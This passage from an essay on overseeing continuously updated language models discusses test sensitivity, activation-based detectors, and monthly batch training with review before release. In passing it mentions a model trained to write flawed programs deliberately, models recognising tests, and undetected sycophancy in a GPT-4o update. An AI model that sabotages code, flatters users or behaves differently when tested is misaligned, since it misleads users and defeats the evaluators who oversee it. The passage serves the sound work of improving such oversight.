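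A test that can only detect differences of a few points or more is too coarse to compare consecutive checkpoints in a fast stream, but it could compare the current checkpoint with one from months ago. It should report each kind of behaviour separately, because in a preliminary experiment the overall score stayed the same while particular behaviours changed. The experiments used only two small models, and the questions were recognizable as tests.

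Methods that read a model's internal activations can also miss faults that nobody planted. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that was almost perfect at finding flawed programs from a model trained to write them deliberately, but it did little better than guessing on programs from their own RLHF-trained model. Automated audits are therefore most reliable for faults that someone has already thought to test for, which did not include sycophancy in GPT-4o.

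### Learning in batches

A developer can instead freeze the model while users work with it, collect their feedback for a few weeks, train a new candidate and review it properly before release. The model still learns from live users, but each batch of feedback goes into a bounded training run. Anthropic's roughly weekly updates in 2022 followed this pattern, though their feedback came from human comparisons.

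With monthly batches, a company has 12 releases a year to review. Each one changes the model more than a five-hour update would, so a fault may be larger, but it is also easier to measure. Evaluators have time to design new tests, read responses at length and compare the candidate with every earlier release. If the candidate fails, the old model stays in service. Human reviewers can still miss persuasive mistakes and models can still recognise tests, but monthly batches allow time to investigate both problems.

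Collecting each batch of feedback from a frozen model slows learning, because the feedback describes the new policy less and less accurately as training proceeds. Developers also can't adapt the weights to a sudden change in what users need. Some urgent changes don't require new weights, though. OpenAI's first fix for the GPT-4o update, for example, was a new system prompt.

Feng and colleagues suggest a compromise for medical software, in which experts review it comprehensively every couple of years and an automatic policy approves updates in between. A language model that changes several times a day would need expert reviews much more often. The experts would also need to compare the current checkpoint with the last one they approved, and the developer would have to keep that older checkpoint ready to restore.
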